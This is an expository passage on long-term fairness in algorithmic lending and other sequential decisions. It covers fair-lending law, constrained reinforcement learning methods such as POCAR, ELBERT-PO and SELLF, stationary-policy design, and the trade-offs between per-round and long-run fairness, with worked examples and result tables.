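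Two fair-housing and community groups and two firms that help lenders test for discrimination sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) over its new fair-lending rule on 27 May 2026. They argue that the bureau exceeded its powers, Consumer Finance Monitor reports. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the rule from taking effect in July, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*.

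The rule binds the regulator more clearly than it binds the courts. Black and colleagues note that the rule does not settle whether the Act itself prohibits disparate impact, and that courts have consistently found that the Act does. The Supreme Court had not ruled on that question when Kumar and colleagues wrote, but it had accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Borrowers can sue under either law without waiting for a regulator, so a lender that stops testing because of the new rule is taking a legal risk.

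The European Union similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Li and colleagues note that its Equal Treatment Directive prohibits both in employment.

### Equality promised for later

A lender that plans over many years might want to accept a gap today because it expects the groups to become equal later. The legal tests leave little room for that argument. If the policy treats people differently by race, its good long-run effects do not change that. If the policy is neutral but has a disparate impact, the lender has to show a business need, and equality between groups in ten years is not obviously one. The claimant could also point to any policy that would serve the lender equally well with a smaller gap now.

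Removing disparate impact from the regulation makes gaps between groups easier to defend, whether they are temporary or permanent. A lender with a neutral rule would not have to show the regulator that the rule would eventually lead to equality.

Executive Order 11246 required contractors to write a plan for each workplace, with goals and a timetable, and update it every year, rather than reach equal shares at once. Officials judged whether each firm had made a good-faith effort to carry out its plan. In 2004 they reviewed only about 1% of workplaces, and by 2001 the government had barred just 43 companies from federal contracts for violations. Miller cites a study of contractors in the 1970s, which found that firms rarely met their goals but that those with higher goals made larger gains.

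## Learning algorithms that plan over the whole horizon

A lending algorithm can plan to close a gap over several rounds instead of at once if it chooses its policy for all rounds together and accounts for how each round's decisions change the next round's applicants. A contractor with hiring goals and a timetable does something similar over several years.

Let $r_t$ be the lender's payoff in round $t$ and $d_t$ the gap between the groups in that round, on whichever fairness measure the designer has chosen. The lender looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

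$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}d_t\Big]\le c.$$

Both sums depend on the populations that the policy itself produces, so any improvement a decision brings in later rounds counts in its favor. The limit $c$ applies to the total, so a larger gap in one round is acceptable if the gaps in other rounds are small enough. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studies a stricter version that also plans ahead but requires fairness between groups at every step.

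### Accepting a loss at the start

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply in every round, and the lender cannot tell applicants in the same group apart. A repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 4. In group $a$, 90% repay, so lending to all of them earns 50. In group $b$, 60% repay, so doing the same loses 100. But each round of loans to group $b$ raises its repayment rate by 10 percentage points, up to 90%, while refusals leave it unchanged.

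| Policy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Each later round | Total after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no constraint | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Myopic, demographic parity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planned, demographic parity | −50 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 700 |

Without a constraint, the myopic lender approves only group $a$. Under demographic parity, it would lose 50 by lending to everyone, so it refuses everyone in every round. Both groups then have an approval rate of zero, which satisfies demographic parity, but group $b$ never improves. The planner lends to everyone from the start, and by round 7 it has earned more in total than the unconstrained myopic lender.

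Over ten rounds, the planner would choose this policy even without a fairness constraint, because the loans to group $b$ earn 200 in total. Over five rounds those loans lose 50, so the constraint reduces the planner's earnings from 250 to 200. These results depend on the assumed improvement of 10 points per round. If loans left group $b$'s repayment rate at 60%, a lender following this plan would lose 50 in every round.

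### Known dynamics

Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2021) show how to solve this kind of problem exactly when the lender knows how its decisions change applicants. Their *Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, the published version of their 2019 paper, turns the problem into a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently.

The unknowns in this program are frequencies. Let $\lambda(s,D)$ be the discounted share of time in which an applicant is in state $s$ (a group and a credit score, for example) and receives decision $D$. The lender's total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, and so is each group's average benefit. The frequencies also have to be consistent with how people move between states. If $P_0$ gives the starting shares and $P$ the transition probabilities, then for every state $s'$

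$$\sum_D\lambda(s',D)=(1-\gamma)\,P_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,D}\lambda(s,D)\,P(s'\mid s,D).$$

The left side is the share of time that people spend in $s'$. The right side adds those who start there to those who arrive from elsewhere. These conditions are all linear, and the fairness limit can be added as one more. The solution also gives the policy. For example, if 2% of all time is spent in some state and receiving a loan, and 3% is spent in that state and being refused, the lender should approve 40% of applicants in that state.

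Wen and colleagues prove that the best fair policy sometimes has to be random. For example, a lender might have to approve 40% of identical applicants by lottery, which would be hard to explain to those who lost. Wen and colleagues also prove that sometimes no policy satisfies the fairness limit. But if people's benefit depends only on whether they get a loan, a fair policy always exists, because the lender can give everyone the same chance.

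The limit applies to a discounted average over time, which gives early rounds more weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gap in the first round counts about 2.6 times as much as the same gap in the tenth.

The linear program needs a finite list of states. For larger problems, Wen and colleagues use a search that simulates many random policies, keeps the best and draws the next batch from similar policies. Until enough policies meet the fairness limit, the search keeps those that come closest. Once enough do, it keeps the most profitable of those. The search can settle on a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. With enough simulated runs, the returned policy satisfies the limit with high probability, but halving the permitted gap takes four times as many runs.

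Both methods depend on the transition probabilities, which nobody has measured well for loans. In the loan model that Wen and colleagues use, a refusal lowers the applicant's chance of repaying later. A planner with that model will lend more freely than one that assumes, as Liu's team did, that refusal changes nothing.

### Learning the dynamics while deciding

Yin and colleagues drop the assumption that the lender knows the dynamics. Their algorithm, L-UCBFair, learns them from its own decisions on live applicants. It works in episodes of a fixed number of rounds:

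1. From all the data so far, it estimates how much reward and how much fairness each possible choice of cut-offs would lead to over the rest of the episode.
2. It adds a bonus to both estimates where it has little data, much as the exploring hiring algorithm did.
3. It picks cut-offs partly at random, favouring those with a high value of reward plus $\nu$ times fairness.
4. After the episode, it raises the weight $\nu$ if estimated fairness fell short of the target and lowers it if there was some to spare.

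Yin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, two totals stay limited at once: the reward lost compared with the best fair policy, and the unfairness beyond the limit. With $K$ episodes of $H$ rounds and $d$ features describing the population and the decision, both grow roughly no faster than

$$H^2\sqrt{d^3K}.$$

Quadrupling the number of episodes at most doubles the limit, so the limit per episode falls by at least half. An episode can lose at most $H$ units of reward, so the limit is useful only once it falls below $H$ per episode. Ignoring constants, that takes $H^2d^3$ episodes, or 22.5 million with 150 rounds and ten features. For a lender that updates its cut-offs monthly, a single episode would last twelve and a half years.

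The applicants in those episodes are real people, and some get a refusal or a risky loan mainly so that the algorithm can learn. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that such violations of fairness may be hard to justify to the people affected. The proof also assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in the chosen features. In the experiments, a neural network had estimated suitable features before the algorithm began learning.

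Because real populations may not fit the linear assumption, the same paper tests an ordinary deep reinforcement learning program, R-TD3, which has no guarantee. It minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\Big(1-\frac tH\Big)\,\text{loss}_t+\frac tH\,d_t\Big],$$

so fairness has a weight of 10% in round 15 of 150 and 90% in round 135.

Yin and colleagues compared both methods with a myopic fair policy that retrains every round to minimise immediate loss and unfairness, weighted equally. They simulated two groups in which people copy what works for others, with features fitted to the Adult census data. They ran each method for 150 rounds from the same 16 starting populations. The task was to accept as many qualified people as possible under demographic parity. The myopic fair policy drove the groups' qualification rates apart, and its violations of parity grew over time. Both planning methods led the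 two groups to high qualification rates and had a lower average loss.

The task put the myopic policy at a disadvantage because the reward counted the qualified people accepted, with no penalty for accepting unqualified ones. A myopic policy therefore gains by accepting as many people as it can. In the second, fully synthetic test, high acceptance rates made people less likely to be qualified later, so the planner did better by accepting fewer at first. A lender that loses money on defaults would already have a reason to accept fewer people. The test shows that a planner can learn to give up reward now for a more qualified population later, but it probably overstates the advantage over a real myopic lender.

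A planner can also pursue a limit on the gap between groups' qualification rates, which a myopic lender can't do because today's decisions don't change today's rates. When Yin and colleagues set this limit instead of parity, both planning methods brought the groups to equal qualification rates.

### Changing the learning signal

Many reinforcement learning programs adjust a policy using an estimate called the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the average from the same state. The program takes actions with a positive advantage more often and those with a negative one less often. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, lower the advantage when fairness is poor. If $A_t$ is the ordinary advantage, $d_t$ the gap and $\omega$ the gap the designer tolerates, their version (known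 as POCAR) uses

$$\beta_0A_t+\beta_1\min(0,\;\omega-d_t)+\beta_2\min(0,\;d_t-d_{t+1}),$$

where the last term applies only if the gap is above $\omega$. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, all three weights are 1, and an action has an advantage of 0.06. If the gap goes from 0.10 to 0.12, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.02, and the action ends up at −0.01. If the gap falls to 0.07, only the first penalty applies, and the action stays slightly positive.

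The first penalty can steer the program only if the current action affects the current gap, because otherwise every possible action gets the same penalty. Valdrighi and colleagues faced this problem when they reused the method with qualification rates as the measure, so they penalised the next round's gap instead.

Yu and colleagues do not prove a limit on the resulting unfairness. They tested POCAR in three simulators, two of them from the ML-fairness-gym study. In the first, an agent spreads six units of attention over several sites to discover incidents. Incidents become rarer at a site that gets attention and more common at one that gets none. With five sites, the learned policies collected more reward than a myopic rule that sends each unit wherever an incident is most likely. With ten sites, six units could not cover them all, and incidents got out of control under the myopic rule.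 POCAR performed best overall with ten sites. It was about as fair as constrained policy optimisation, a general method for learning under constraints, and trained two to three times faster.

The lending test included a myopic fair baseline, a bank that maximises immediate profit while equalising true positive rates. Unlike the learning programs, this bank knew the exact score distributions and repayment probabilities. It was the fairest policy over ten trials. POCAR made more money but had a somewhat larger fairness gap, even though Yu and colleagues describe their learned policies as strictly better than earlier strategies.

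The third test involved vaccinating people in a small social network, one dose per round. POCAR did no better there than the simpler approach of subtracting a fairness penalty from the reward. Both were fairer than the hand-written rules and kept more people healthy.

The vaccination test also shows how much the choice of fairness measure matters. The test defined fairness as two communities receiving the same number of doses per new infection. A dose has no effect on someone who is already infected or has recovered, but it still counts toward this measure. A program could therefore close the gap by giving useless doses to the community with fewer doses per new infection. Yu and colleagues warn that their method is optimal only for the stated goal and fairness measure, and that the best way to satisfy a measure may not be socially acceptable.

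In all of these experiments, the programs were also tested in the same simulators they trained in. A policy that exploits a quirk of its simulator would score well there but could fail with real applicants. A better test would train a policy under one set of assumptions about borrowers and evaluate it under another.

### Following the gradient of a ratio

The methods so far limit unfairness that adds up round by round. The pooled rate does not add up in this way, as explained earlier, so it needs a different calculation. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) derive one in *Equal Long-term Benefit Rate*. Let $S_g$ and $N_g$ be group $g$'s expected total supply and demand, so that $S_g/N_g$ is its benefit rate. Their algorithm, ELBERT-PO, maximises

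$$\text{total reward}-\alpha\left(\frac{S_a}{N_a}-\frac{S_b}{N_b}\right)^2.$$

To improve a policy step by step, the program needs the gradient of each ratio, meaning how the ratio responds to small changes in the policy. Standard methods can estimate the gradients of $S_g$ and $N_g$, since both are ordinary sums over time. The quotient rule then gives

$$\nabla\frac{S_g}{N_g}=\frac{\nabla S_g}{N_g}-\frac{S_g\,\nabla N_g}{N_g^2}$$

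$$=\frac1{N_g}\Big(\nabla S_g-\frac{S_g}{N_g}\,\nabla N_g\Big).$$

The bracket is the gradient of a plain sum over rounds. Each round adds its supply minus the product of the group's current benefit rate and that round's demand. This is the fixed-target sum from the arithmetic section, with the current rate as the target. The program recalculates the rate as the policy changes.

Suppose 60 of group $b$'s 100 qualified applicants get a loan. Approving one more of them raises the group's rate by one percentage point. If the lender's policy helps another person become qualified but then refuses them, the rate falls by about 0.6 points. When group $b$ is behind, the program therefore has an incentive to avoid creating qualified applicants it would not approve. The shrinking demand that Xu and colleagues warn about could arise this way during training.

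In reported experiments, ELBERT-PO greatly reduced bias in three simulated environments while keeping rewards high. Its gradient formula is exact, but gradient ascent can still end at a policy that is only locally optimal.

### Learning from accepted applicants

A simulator can give the learning program every applicant's true outcome, but a real lender sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts, a problem known as selective labels. A program that measures true positive rates only among accepted applicants always finds a gap of zero between groups, so it maximises profit without any correction for fairness.

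With other measures, the program can learn a policy that hides the problem. If the goal is equal qualification rates, it can accept similar mixes of qualified and unqualified borrowers from both groups, whatever the rest of each group looks like. Valdrighi and colleagues designed an algorithm called SELLF to avoid this.

SELLF predicts the missing outcomes and also estimates how far the predictions might distort the measured gap. Let $\rho_g$ be the share of group $g$ that the lender refuses, and $e_g$ the amount by which the predictions overstate the qualification rate among the people refused. For qualification rates, the relation is

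$$\text{measured gap}=\text{true gap}+\rho_a e_a-\rho_b e_b.$$

If the lender refuses 40% of group $a$ and 80% of group $b$, and the predictions are 5 points too high for group $a$ and 10 for group $b$, the distortion is $2-8=-6$ points. A true gap of 6 points would then be measured as zero. Keeping the measured gap and the distortion within 2.5 points each is enough to keep the true gap within 5 points. The conditions are stricter for true positive rates.

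The lender cannot observe $e_g$ directly, so SELLF estimates it from accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones. If people with a certain score make up 20% of those refused but only 1% of those accepted, each accepted person with that score counts 20 times, so a few people can determine the estimate. SELLF therefore also penalises policies that separate the accepted and the refused too sharply, which in practice means sometimes approving people whom a profit-maximising lender would refuse.

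Valdrighi and colleagues tested SELLF in simulations based on credit scores, the COMPAS criminal records and a Brazilian school exam. The table shows the average true gap between groups and the accumulated funds of the lender, court or school, which started with 1,000. The gap is in true positive rates for lending, decision accuracy for bail and qualification rates for admission. PPO is a standard learning algorithm that only maximises reward.

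| Method | Lending | Bail | School admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 38 points, 1,625 | 9 points, 999 | 15 points, 1,220 |
| POCAR | 37 points, 1,627 | 6 points, 839 | 14 points, 1,203 |
| ELBERT-PO | 30 points, 1,630 | 12 points, 758 | 18 points, 1,211 |
| POCAR given the true outcomes | 5 points, 1,157 | 8 points, 920 | 12 points, 1,069 |
| SELLF | 3 points, 1,246 | 5 points, 991 | 12 points, 1,132 |

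In lending, POCAR and ELBERT-PO left fairness gaps of 30 points or more because they measured fairness only among accepted applicants. POCAR's gap fell to 5 points when it was given every applicant's outcome. SELLF had a slightly smaller gap without that data, and earned more, because it approved more people, including riskier ones.

SELLF still reduced the lender's profit by about 60%, from 625 with PPO to 246. A variant that refused outright anyone with less than a 25% chance of approval kept the gap at 5 points and earned 326. That is closer to how banks behave, but SELLF's guarantee assumes the lender has sometimes accepted people like those it now refuses, and the variant breaks that assumption.

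None of the methods got near the 5-point limit in school admission. Qualification there depends mostly on where students start and how the simulator changes them, so decisions about who joins a preparatory course have little influence. In a lending test that measured accuracy, doubling the best weight on SELLF's additional penalty led it to accept too many people and produced the largest true gap of any setting.

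The bail results also depend on the designer's choices. The reward omits the harm that jail does to the defendant, and the simulation deducts nothing from the court's total for keeping someone in jail. A court that jailed everyone would therefore finish with its original 1,000, more than any method in the table.

Each program trained for 500,000 simulated steps. A bank that trained one on its customers would make many real decisions with unfinished policies. Valdrighi and colleagues recognise that this may be infeasible where decisions have serious consequences, and they want to adapt SELLF to learn from historical records instead. But a strict lender's records would include few loans to risky applicants, and the method most needs the outcomes of those loans. Valdrighi and colleagues also assume that the population always responds to decisions in the same way, and they suggest retraining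 periodically if it does not.

### Recommendations and the people who supply them

Online platforms face a similar problem when they decide whose work to recommend. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives an example with three creators and three groups of users. Groups 1 and 2 have 100 users each, and group 3 has 10. A user's satisfaction with a recommendation ranges from 0 to 1.

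| | Creator 1 | Creator 2 | Creator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A myopic platform shows all users their favourite creator, and every user's satisfaction is 0.9. But Creator 2 reaches only 10 of 210 users, or about 5%, and creators in this model tend to leave if they reach fewer than 10%. Once Creator 2 leaves, group 3's satisfaction falls to 0.2.

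The platform can prevent this by guaranteeing every creator a minimum audience, but then it must also promote Creator 3, whom hardly anyone likes. De Pasquale and colleagues get better results with a version of equal opportunity, which keeps Creator 2 without promoting Creator 3 by guaranteeing each creator an audience in proportion to how much users value their work.

De Pasquale and colleagues argue that fairness can improve a system's overall performance when the platform optimises it over time. In this example, however, it mainly moves satisfaction from one group to another. To give Creator 2 a safe 15% of the audience, the platform must show Creator 2's work to about 21 users in group 2, who each lose 0.5 in satisfaction, or nearly 11 in total. The 10 users in group 3 each avoid a loss of 0.7, or 7 in total. If group 3 had 20 users, the intervention would cause a loss of 6.5 and prevent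 a loss of 14, so total satisfaction would rise.

A platform also has to choose each recommendation within seconds, while creators take months to leave. De Pasquale and colleagues therefore suggest combining a slow planner with a fast rule. The planner sets the audience that each group of creators should reach over some period. The rule raises the scores of groups that have fallen behind their target, in proportion to the shortfall. A news site could promote sports writers at weekends, when many sports readers visit, so that it needs to promote them less on Monday. The fast rule is simple enough for a large platform to run, but De Pasquale and colleagues note that recommenders based on reinforcement learning are still largely experimental.

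### When repeated retraining is enough

The simpler alternative is to refit a fair rule to the latest data each round, without modelling how people respond. This requires no transition probabilities and no deliberate experiments on applicants. The myopic fair policy in Yin and colleagues' experiments took this approach, and it led to a worse population.

Retraining is enough if the algorithm's decisions don't affect how the population changes. In that case, accepting a loss today can't improve tomorrow's applicants, so planning ahead can help only by shifting some of the permitted unfairness from one round to another.

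Per-step constraints can also be enough when decisions do change the population. In the example at the start of this section, the myopic lender under demographic parity refuses everyone because group $b$ starts at 60%. If that group started at 75%, lending to it would lose 25 per round, less than the 50 that group $a$ earns. The myopic lender would then approve everyone, group $b$ would improve, and the result would be the same as with planning. The two policies differ only if group $b$ starts below 70%. The lending model of Williams and Kolter is another case where per-step constraints bring the groups together without planning for fairness.

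A lender that starts below such a threshold has to decide whether to trust its forecast that loans will help. It can limit the risk by first lending to 10 people in group $b$ instead of 100, which would cost it 10 in the first round. It could then compare their later repayment with that of similar people it had refused. But 10 borrowers are too few to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points. Even with 100 borrowers in each of two rounds, the difference between their repayment rates would have a standard error of about 7 points. The lender would therefore need to make several hundred loans, most of them at an expected loss, before it could rely on the result.

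## Steering towards a fair end state, and the cost to people judged on the way

A lender can first choose the population it wants to end up with and then make decisions that lead there, rather than limiting the gap between groups in every round. This requires a forecast of how loans and refusals change people. The lender may also have to treat the groups unequally until they reach the target.

### Maximising the protected group's gain

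Liu and colleagues suggested a simple version of this idea for their one-round lending model. The lender raises the protected group's mean score as much as it can, while giving up less than a fixed amount of profit $\delta$:

$$\max\;\Delta\mu\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{highest possible profit}-\text{actual profit}<\delta.$$

The solution is a cut-off. The lender approves members of the protected group from the highest score down and stops when another loan would lower the group's mean or when the budget runs out.

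In the worked example for that model, the protected group does best when the lender approves 30% of its members. That is 20 more loans than the lender would make to maximise profit, all to people with a 70% chance of repaying. The extra loans reduce profit from 275 to 265, and under this policy the group's mean rises by 6.75 points. Demographic parity reduces profit to 220 and lowers the mean by 4.5 points. A lender willing to give up only 5 units of profit could make 10 of the 20 extra loans, and the mean would rise by 6 points.

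The rule ignores the other group. In the example, the gap between the groups still widens by about 25 points, compared with 26 under profit maximisation. It prevents the harm a badly chosen constraint can do, but it is not designed to make the groups equal.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator could rely on this rule only if the forecast of outcomes were accurate. If each refusal in the example lowered a person's score by 40 points instead of leaving it unchanged, the group would do best if the lender approved everyone in it, including the 70% of people who are as likely to default as to repay.

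### One fixed policy that leads to the target

Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, look for a single policy that leads to a fair population from any starting point and never has to change. They model each group's credit scores as a Markov chain, in which a person's next score depends on the present score but not on earlier ones. For a person in group $g$, the chance of moving from score $x$ to score $x'$ is

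$$P_g(x\to x')=\sum_{D,Y}\Pr(D\mid x,g)\,\Pr(Y\mid x,g)\,\Pr(x'\mid x,D,Y,g).$$

The first factor is the lender's policy, the second is the chance of repayment, and the third is how the score changes after each combination of decision and repayment. If all three stay fixed, the population can settle into a stationary state, in which the share $f_g(x)$ of people at each score stays the same even though individuals still move up and down:

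$$f_g(x')=\sum_x f_g(x)\,P_g(x\to x').$$

A standard theorem gives conditions under which a chain reaches the same stationary state from every starting point. People must be able to get from any score to any other, possibly over several rounds, and they must not move round in a fixed cycle. The method uses this theorem in three steps:

1. Estimate from past records how likely people are to repay and how their scores change after each decision.
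2. State what should hold in the stationary population, such as the highest possible profit with a gap in true positive rates of at most one percentage point.
3. Search for approval probabilities that meet both this target and the theorem's conditions.

Suppose that scores are either high or low. The lender approves everyone with a high score, and each round 10% of them drop to a low score. Low scorers have a 10% chance of rising to a high score if the lender refuses them. If it approves them, the chance is 40% in group $a$ and 30% in group $b$.

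| Low scorers approved | Group $a$ with high scores in the end | Group $b$ with high scores in the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| All | 80% | 75% |
| Two thirds in $a$, all in $b$ | 75% | 75% |

A lender that approved everyone would satisfy demographic parity and equal opportunity in every round, but group $b$ would stay five points behind. The last policy makes the groups equal. If group $a$ starts at 75% and group $b$ at 35%, the gap falls from 40 points to 24 after one round and to 3 after five. But to keep the groups equal, the lender must continue to refuse a third of group $a$'s low scorers while approving everyone with the same score in group $b$.

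A fixed policy has practical advantages. Applicants with the same score in the same group have the same chance of a loan this year and next, and the lender can calculate where the policy leads before using it. The lender can also learn the policy from another bank's records, even if that bank's customers have different scores, as long as scores and repayment work the same way at both banks. If the search shows that no policy can reach the target, the designer has to change the target or something other than the lending decisions.

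### Tests of the fixed policy

Rateike and colleagues tested the method on populations that started from real data and changed according to assumed rules. In the lending test, they divided FICO scores into four levels and set the break-even point at an 80% chance of repayment. The policy reduced the gap in true positive rates to one point or less from a range of randomly chosen starting populations. It made only slightly less profit than a lender that retrained every round with no fairness constraint. A lender that retrained every round under an equal opportunity constraint reached a similar level of fairness, but only by approving everyone.

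The fixed policy was not always fair on the way to the fair end state. The test also made lending look safer for borrowers than it is, because Rateike and colleagues assumed that a default leaves a borrower's credit score unchanged.

They also tested what happens when the decision-maker has to estimate the dynamics. They simulated a history of repeated decisions from the 5,278 COMPAS records and learned policies from it, again aiming for a gap of at most one point. The table shows the results after 200 rounds, with the average gap calculated from the reported totals.

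| Source of the policy | Final payoff | Final gap, in points | Average gap over 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | 0.049 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Past records only | 0.049 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Live decisions only | 0.043 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Past records, then live updates | 0.049 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The policy learned from past records earned almost as much as the ideal one but left a gap seven times the target. Updating it during use solved most of the problem. But the policy is then no longer fixed, and applicants who arrive before the updates are still affected by its mistakes.

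### What the early losses cost

Some loans in such a plan lose money at first. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang study how large these losses can be. They sort applicants by what the lender and the borrower can each expect from a loan.

| | Expected score rises | Expected score falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Lender expects a profit** | Profitable and improving | Extractive candidates |
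| **Lender expects a loss** | Investment candidates | Unprofitable and degrading |

Like that of Liu and colleagues, the theory assumes that every profitable loan also raises the borrower's expected score, so there are no extractive candidates. In the one-round model's worked example, people with a 90% chance of repaying are profitable and improving, those with a 70% chance are investment candidates, and those with a 50% chance are unprofitable and degrading.

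A policy counts as fair here if the groups' mean scores differ by no more than a tolerance $\alpha$ after the lender's decisions. The price of fairness is the share of profit that the lender gives up to achieve this, in the worst case:

$$\text{price of fairness}=\max\left(1-\frac{\text{highest profit from a fair policy}}{\text{highest profit from any policy}}\right).$$

In a single round, this quantity can come close to 1 even if the groups are almost identical. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 990 are too risky for any sensible lender to approve. The other ten in group $a$ are certain to repay, and the other ten in group $b$ have a 50% chance. Repayment earns the lender 1 and adds 10 points to the borrower's score. Default costs the lender 1.1 and removes 10 points.

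The most profitable policy is to lend to group $a$'s ten good borrowers, which earns 10 and raises that group's mean by 0.1 points. The lender can't raise group $b$'s mean to match, because loans to its ten better applicants leave their expected scores unchanged. If the gap isn't allowed to grow, the lender has to refuse group $a$'s good borrowers too and loses its whole profit, although the groups differ in only 1% of their members.

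The result depends on a very strict tolerance, so it is less alarming than it sounds. If the gap in this example could grow by 0.05 points, the lender could make five of the ten loans and keep half its profit. If it could grow by 0.1 points, fairness would cost the lender nothing. The more alike the groups are, the smaller the tolerance has to be before the lender loses much profit.

Over many rounds, the lender can follow what Jabbari and Wang call an investment policy, which approves investment candidates as well as profitable applicants. Both kinds of borrower tend to gain points until they reach the maximum score, and from then on the lender earns as much from them as it can. The lender bears the early losses only once, so they take up a smaller share of its profit the longer it lends. If those losses total 200 and the lender would otherwise earn 100 a round, they reduce its profit by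 20% over ten rounds but only 2% over 100.

Bad luck complicates this argument. A borrower whose score should rise on average may still default and drop into the group that nobody will lend to. To rule this out for most people, one version of the proof assumes that the chance of default among investment candidates and profitable applicants is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{N\,x_{\max}},$$

where $x_{\max}$ is the maximum score, $N$ is a large constant, and $\beta$ is a lower limit on how much of the initial gap comes from these two kinds of applicant. If $x_{\max}$ is 100, $\beta$ is 10 points and $N$ is 10, the chance of default can be no more than 1%. A lender would expect to lose money on such a safe borrower only if a default cost it more than 99 times what a repaid loan earned. Liu and colleagues used ratios of four and ten in their tests, so this assumption leaves almost nobody to invest in.

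A second version of the proof avoids the assumption by giving each person many loans before updating their score, so that luck averages out. For 100 rounds with the score changes used in the paper's baseline simulation, the formula requires about 370 loans per person before each update.

Under either version, the lender never approves people in the unprofitable and degrading category, which in the worked example includes 70% of the protected group and 40% of the other group. Even if everyone else reached the maximum score, the groups' mean scores would still differ by 30% of the distance between the excluded people's score and the maximum.

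Jabbari and Wang also ran a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds. The investment policy narrowed the gap, and it earned more than a myopic policy and more than two policies that limited the gap in every round. However, the listed baseline settings don't match the theory. Repayment earned the lender 2 and added 2 points to the borrower's score, while default cost the lender 2 and removed 14 points. The lender therefore broke even at a 50% chance of repayment, and the borrower at 87.5%.

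These settings produce no investment candidates but many extractive ones, so an investment policy approves only some of the people a myopic lender would approve. Its advantage in the simulation therefore seems to come from avoiding profitable loans that harm borrowers. The simulation does not test whether later gains make up for early losses.

### Helping the worst-off first

Investment candidates may not be the people in greatest need. Jabbari and Wang cite a 2025 paper by Wu, Abebe and others, *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics*. It identifies conditions under which putting the worst-off first (a Rawlsian policy) does better in the long run than aiming for the largest total benefit (a utilitarian one).

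This could happen if help eventually makes people self-sufficient. Suppose a charity can help one of two people each year. Helping the better-off person adds 4 to total welfare each year. Helping the worse-off person adds only 2, but after three years that person gains 3 a year without help, and the charity can help the other person instead. A charity that always chose the larger immediate gain would be ahead 12 to 6 after three years. Both approaches would reach 20 after five years, and from then on the charity that started with the worse-off person would be ahead.

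### Changing what happens after a decision

A lender's choice of cut-off may not be enough to close a gap between groups. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang and Hosoi, 2024) models mortgage lending with one cut-off for everyone. Suppose the advantaged group has a higher average chance of repaying, and a larger share of its members exceed any given level above the cut-off. Then its average improves by at least as much as the other group's in the next round, as long as nobody reaches the top or bottom of the scale. Under some conditions, any cut-off either preserves the inequality or harms the better-off group without helping the other.

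The alternative is a structural intervention, which changes the consequences of a decision rather than the decision itself. In the model, a policymaker can reduce the penalty for late payment. In the worked example for the one-round model, a default removes 150 points. If it removed 75, demographic parity would raise the protected group's mean by 12 points instead of lowering it by 4.5, even though the lender would approve the same people.

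A policymaker could reduce the penalty for everyone or only for the disadvantaged group. Zhang and Hosoi find that the better choice depends on how difficult each change is and on how much the policymaker values equality compared with efficiency. Even a policymaker who cares more about efficiency may sometimes do best by reducing the penalty only for the disadvantaged group.

Another structural intervention is to support refused applicants. In one lending simulation, Rateike and colleagues gave them advice on how to improve their chances next time. The lending policy stayed the same, but the share of good borrowers who received loans rose from about 81% to 94% in the long run, and the gap between groups stayed within one percentage point.

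A one-off grant that raises people's scores does not change the stationary state of a Markov chain, because it alters neither the approval policy nor how scores change from round to round. It can still make the path to that state fairer. When Rateike and colleagues changed the scores of three simulated populations in the third round, two of them followed a fairer path, and one of these became fair by the seventh round and remained so. In the third population, the change increased unfairness and delayed convergence, so a badly designed grant could lengthen the time it takes to reach a fair state.

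### The case for fairness in every round

People refused a loan today gain nothing if the groups become equal later. A family that could have repaid a mortgage but was refused may rent for another 15 years, and later equality will mostly benefit other people. The wait can be long. Rateike and colleagues point out that common datasets measure reoffending after two years, that students usually take three to six years to graduate, and that loans can last 30 years. If each round in the example with high and low scores took two years, the five rounds needed to close most of the gap would take a decade.

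A lender that approves too few members of one group could also use a forecast as an excuse, claiming that its plan will produce equality in ten years. Nobody could prove it wrong until then, and the lender would build the forecast, choose the deadline and keep any profit from the delay. A per-step constraint such as demographic parity removes this excuse, because an auditor can check it using this month's decisions.

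The forecast may also be wrong. In the COMPAS test, estimation errors widened the gap from one point to seven, even though the simulated population followed the model's rules exactly. Real people may not follow those rules at all. Rateike and colleagues warn that people may change their behaviour if a policy neglects their immediate needs, which would alter the dynamics the plan relies on. If refused applicants stopped applying, for example, the policy might never achieve equality, and the earlier refusals would have served no purpose.

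Supporters of long-run planning can reply that per-step constraints depend on a forecast too, though an unstated one. Anyone who defends demographic parity as a way to help a group assumes that the extra loans will do more good than harm. In the worked example for the one-round model, parity does better for the protected group than profit maximisation only if a refusal lowers a score by more than about 20 points. A regulator who imposed parity without considering refusals would be guessing that the true figure was higher, and nobody would compensate the borrowers who defaulted if that guess was wrong.

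This reply is weaker against people who see equal treatment as a right. They think a qualified applicant should have the same chance of a loan in either group, whatever that does to average scores later, so their argument doesn't depend on a forecast. It supports equal opportunity better than demographic parity, which can require a lender to approve people who will default. Accepting the argument also means accepting that the groups may stay unequal for ever.

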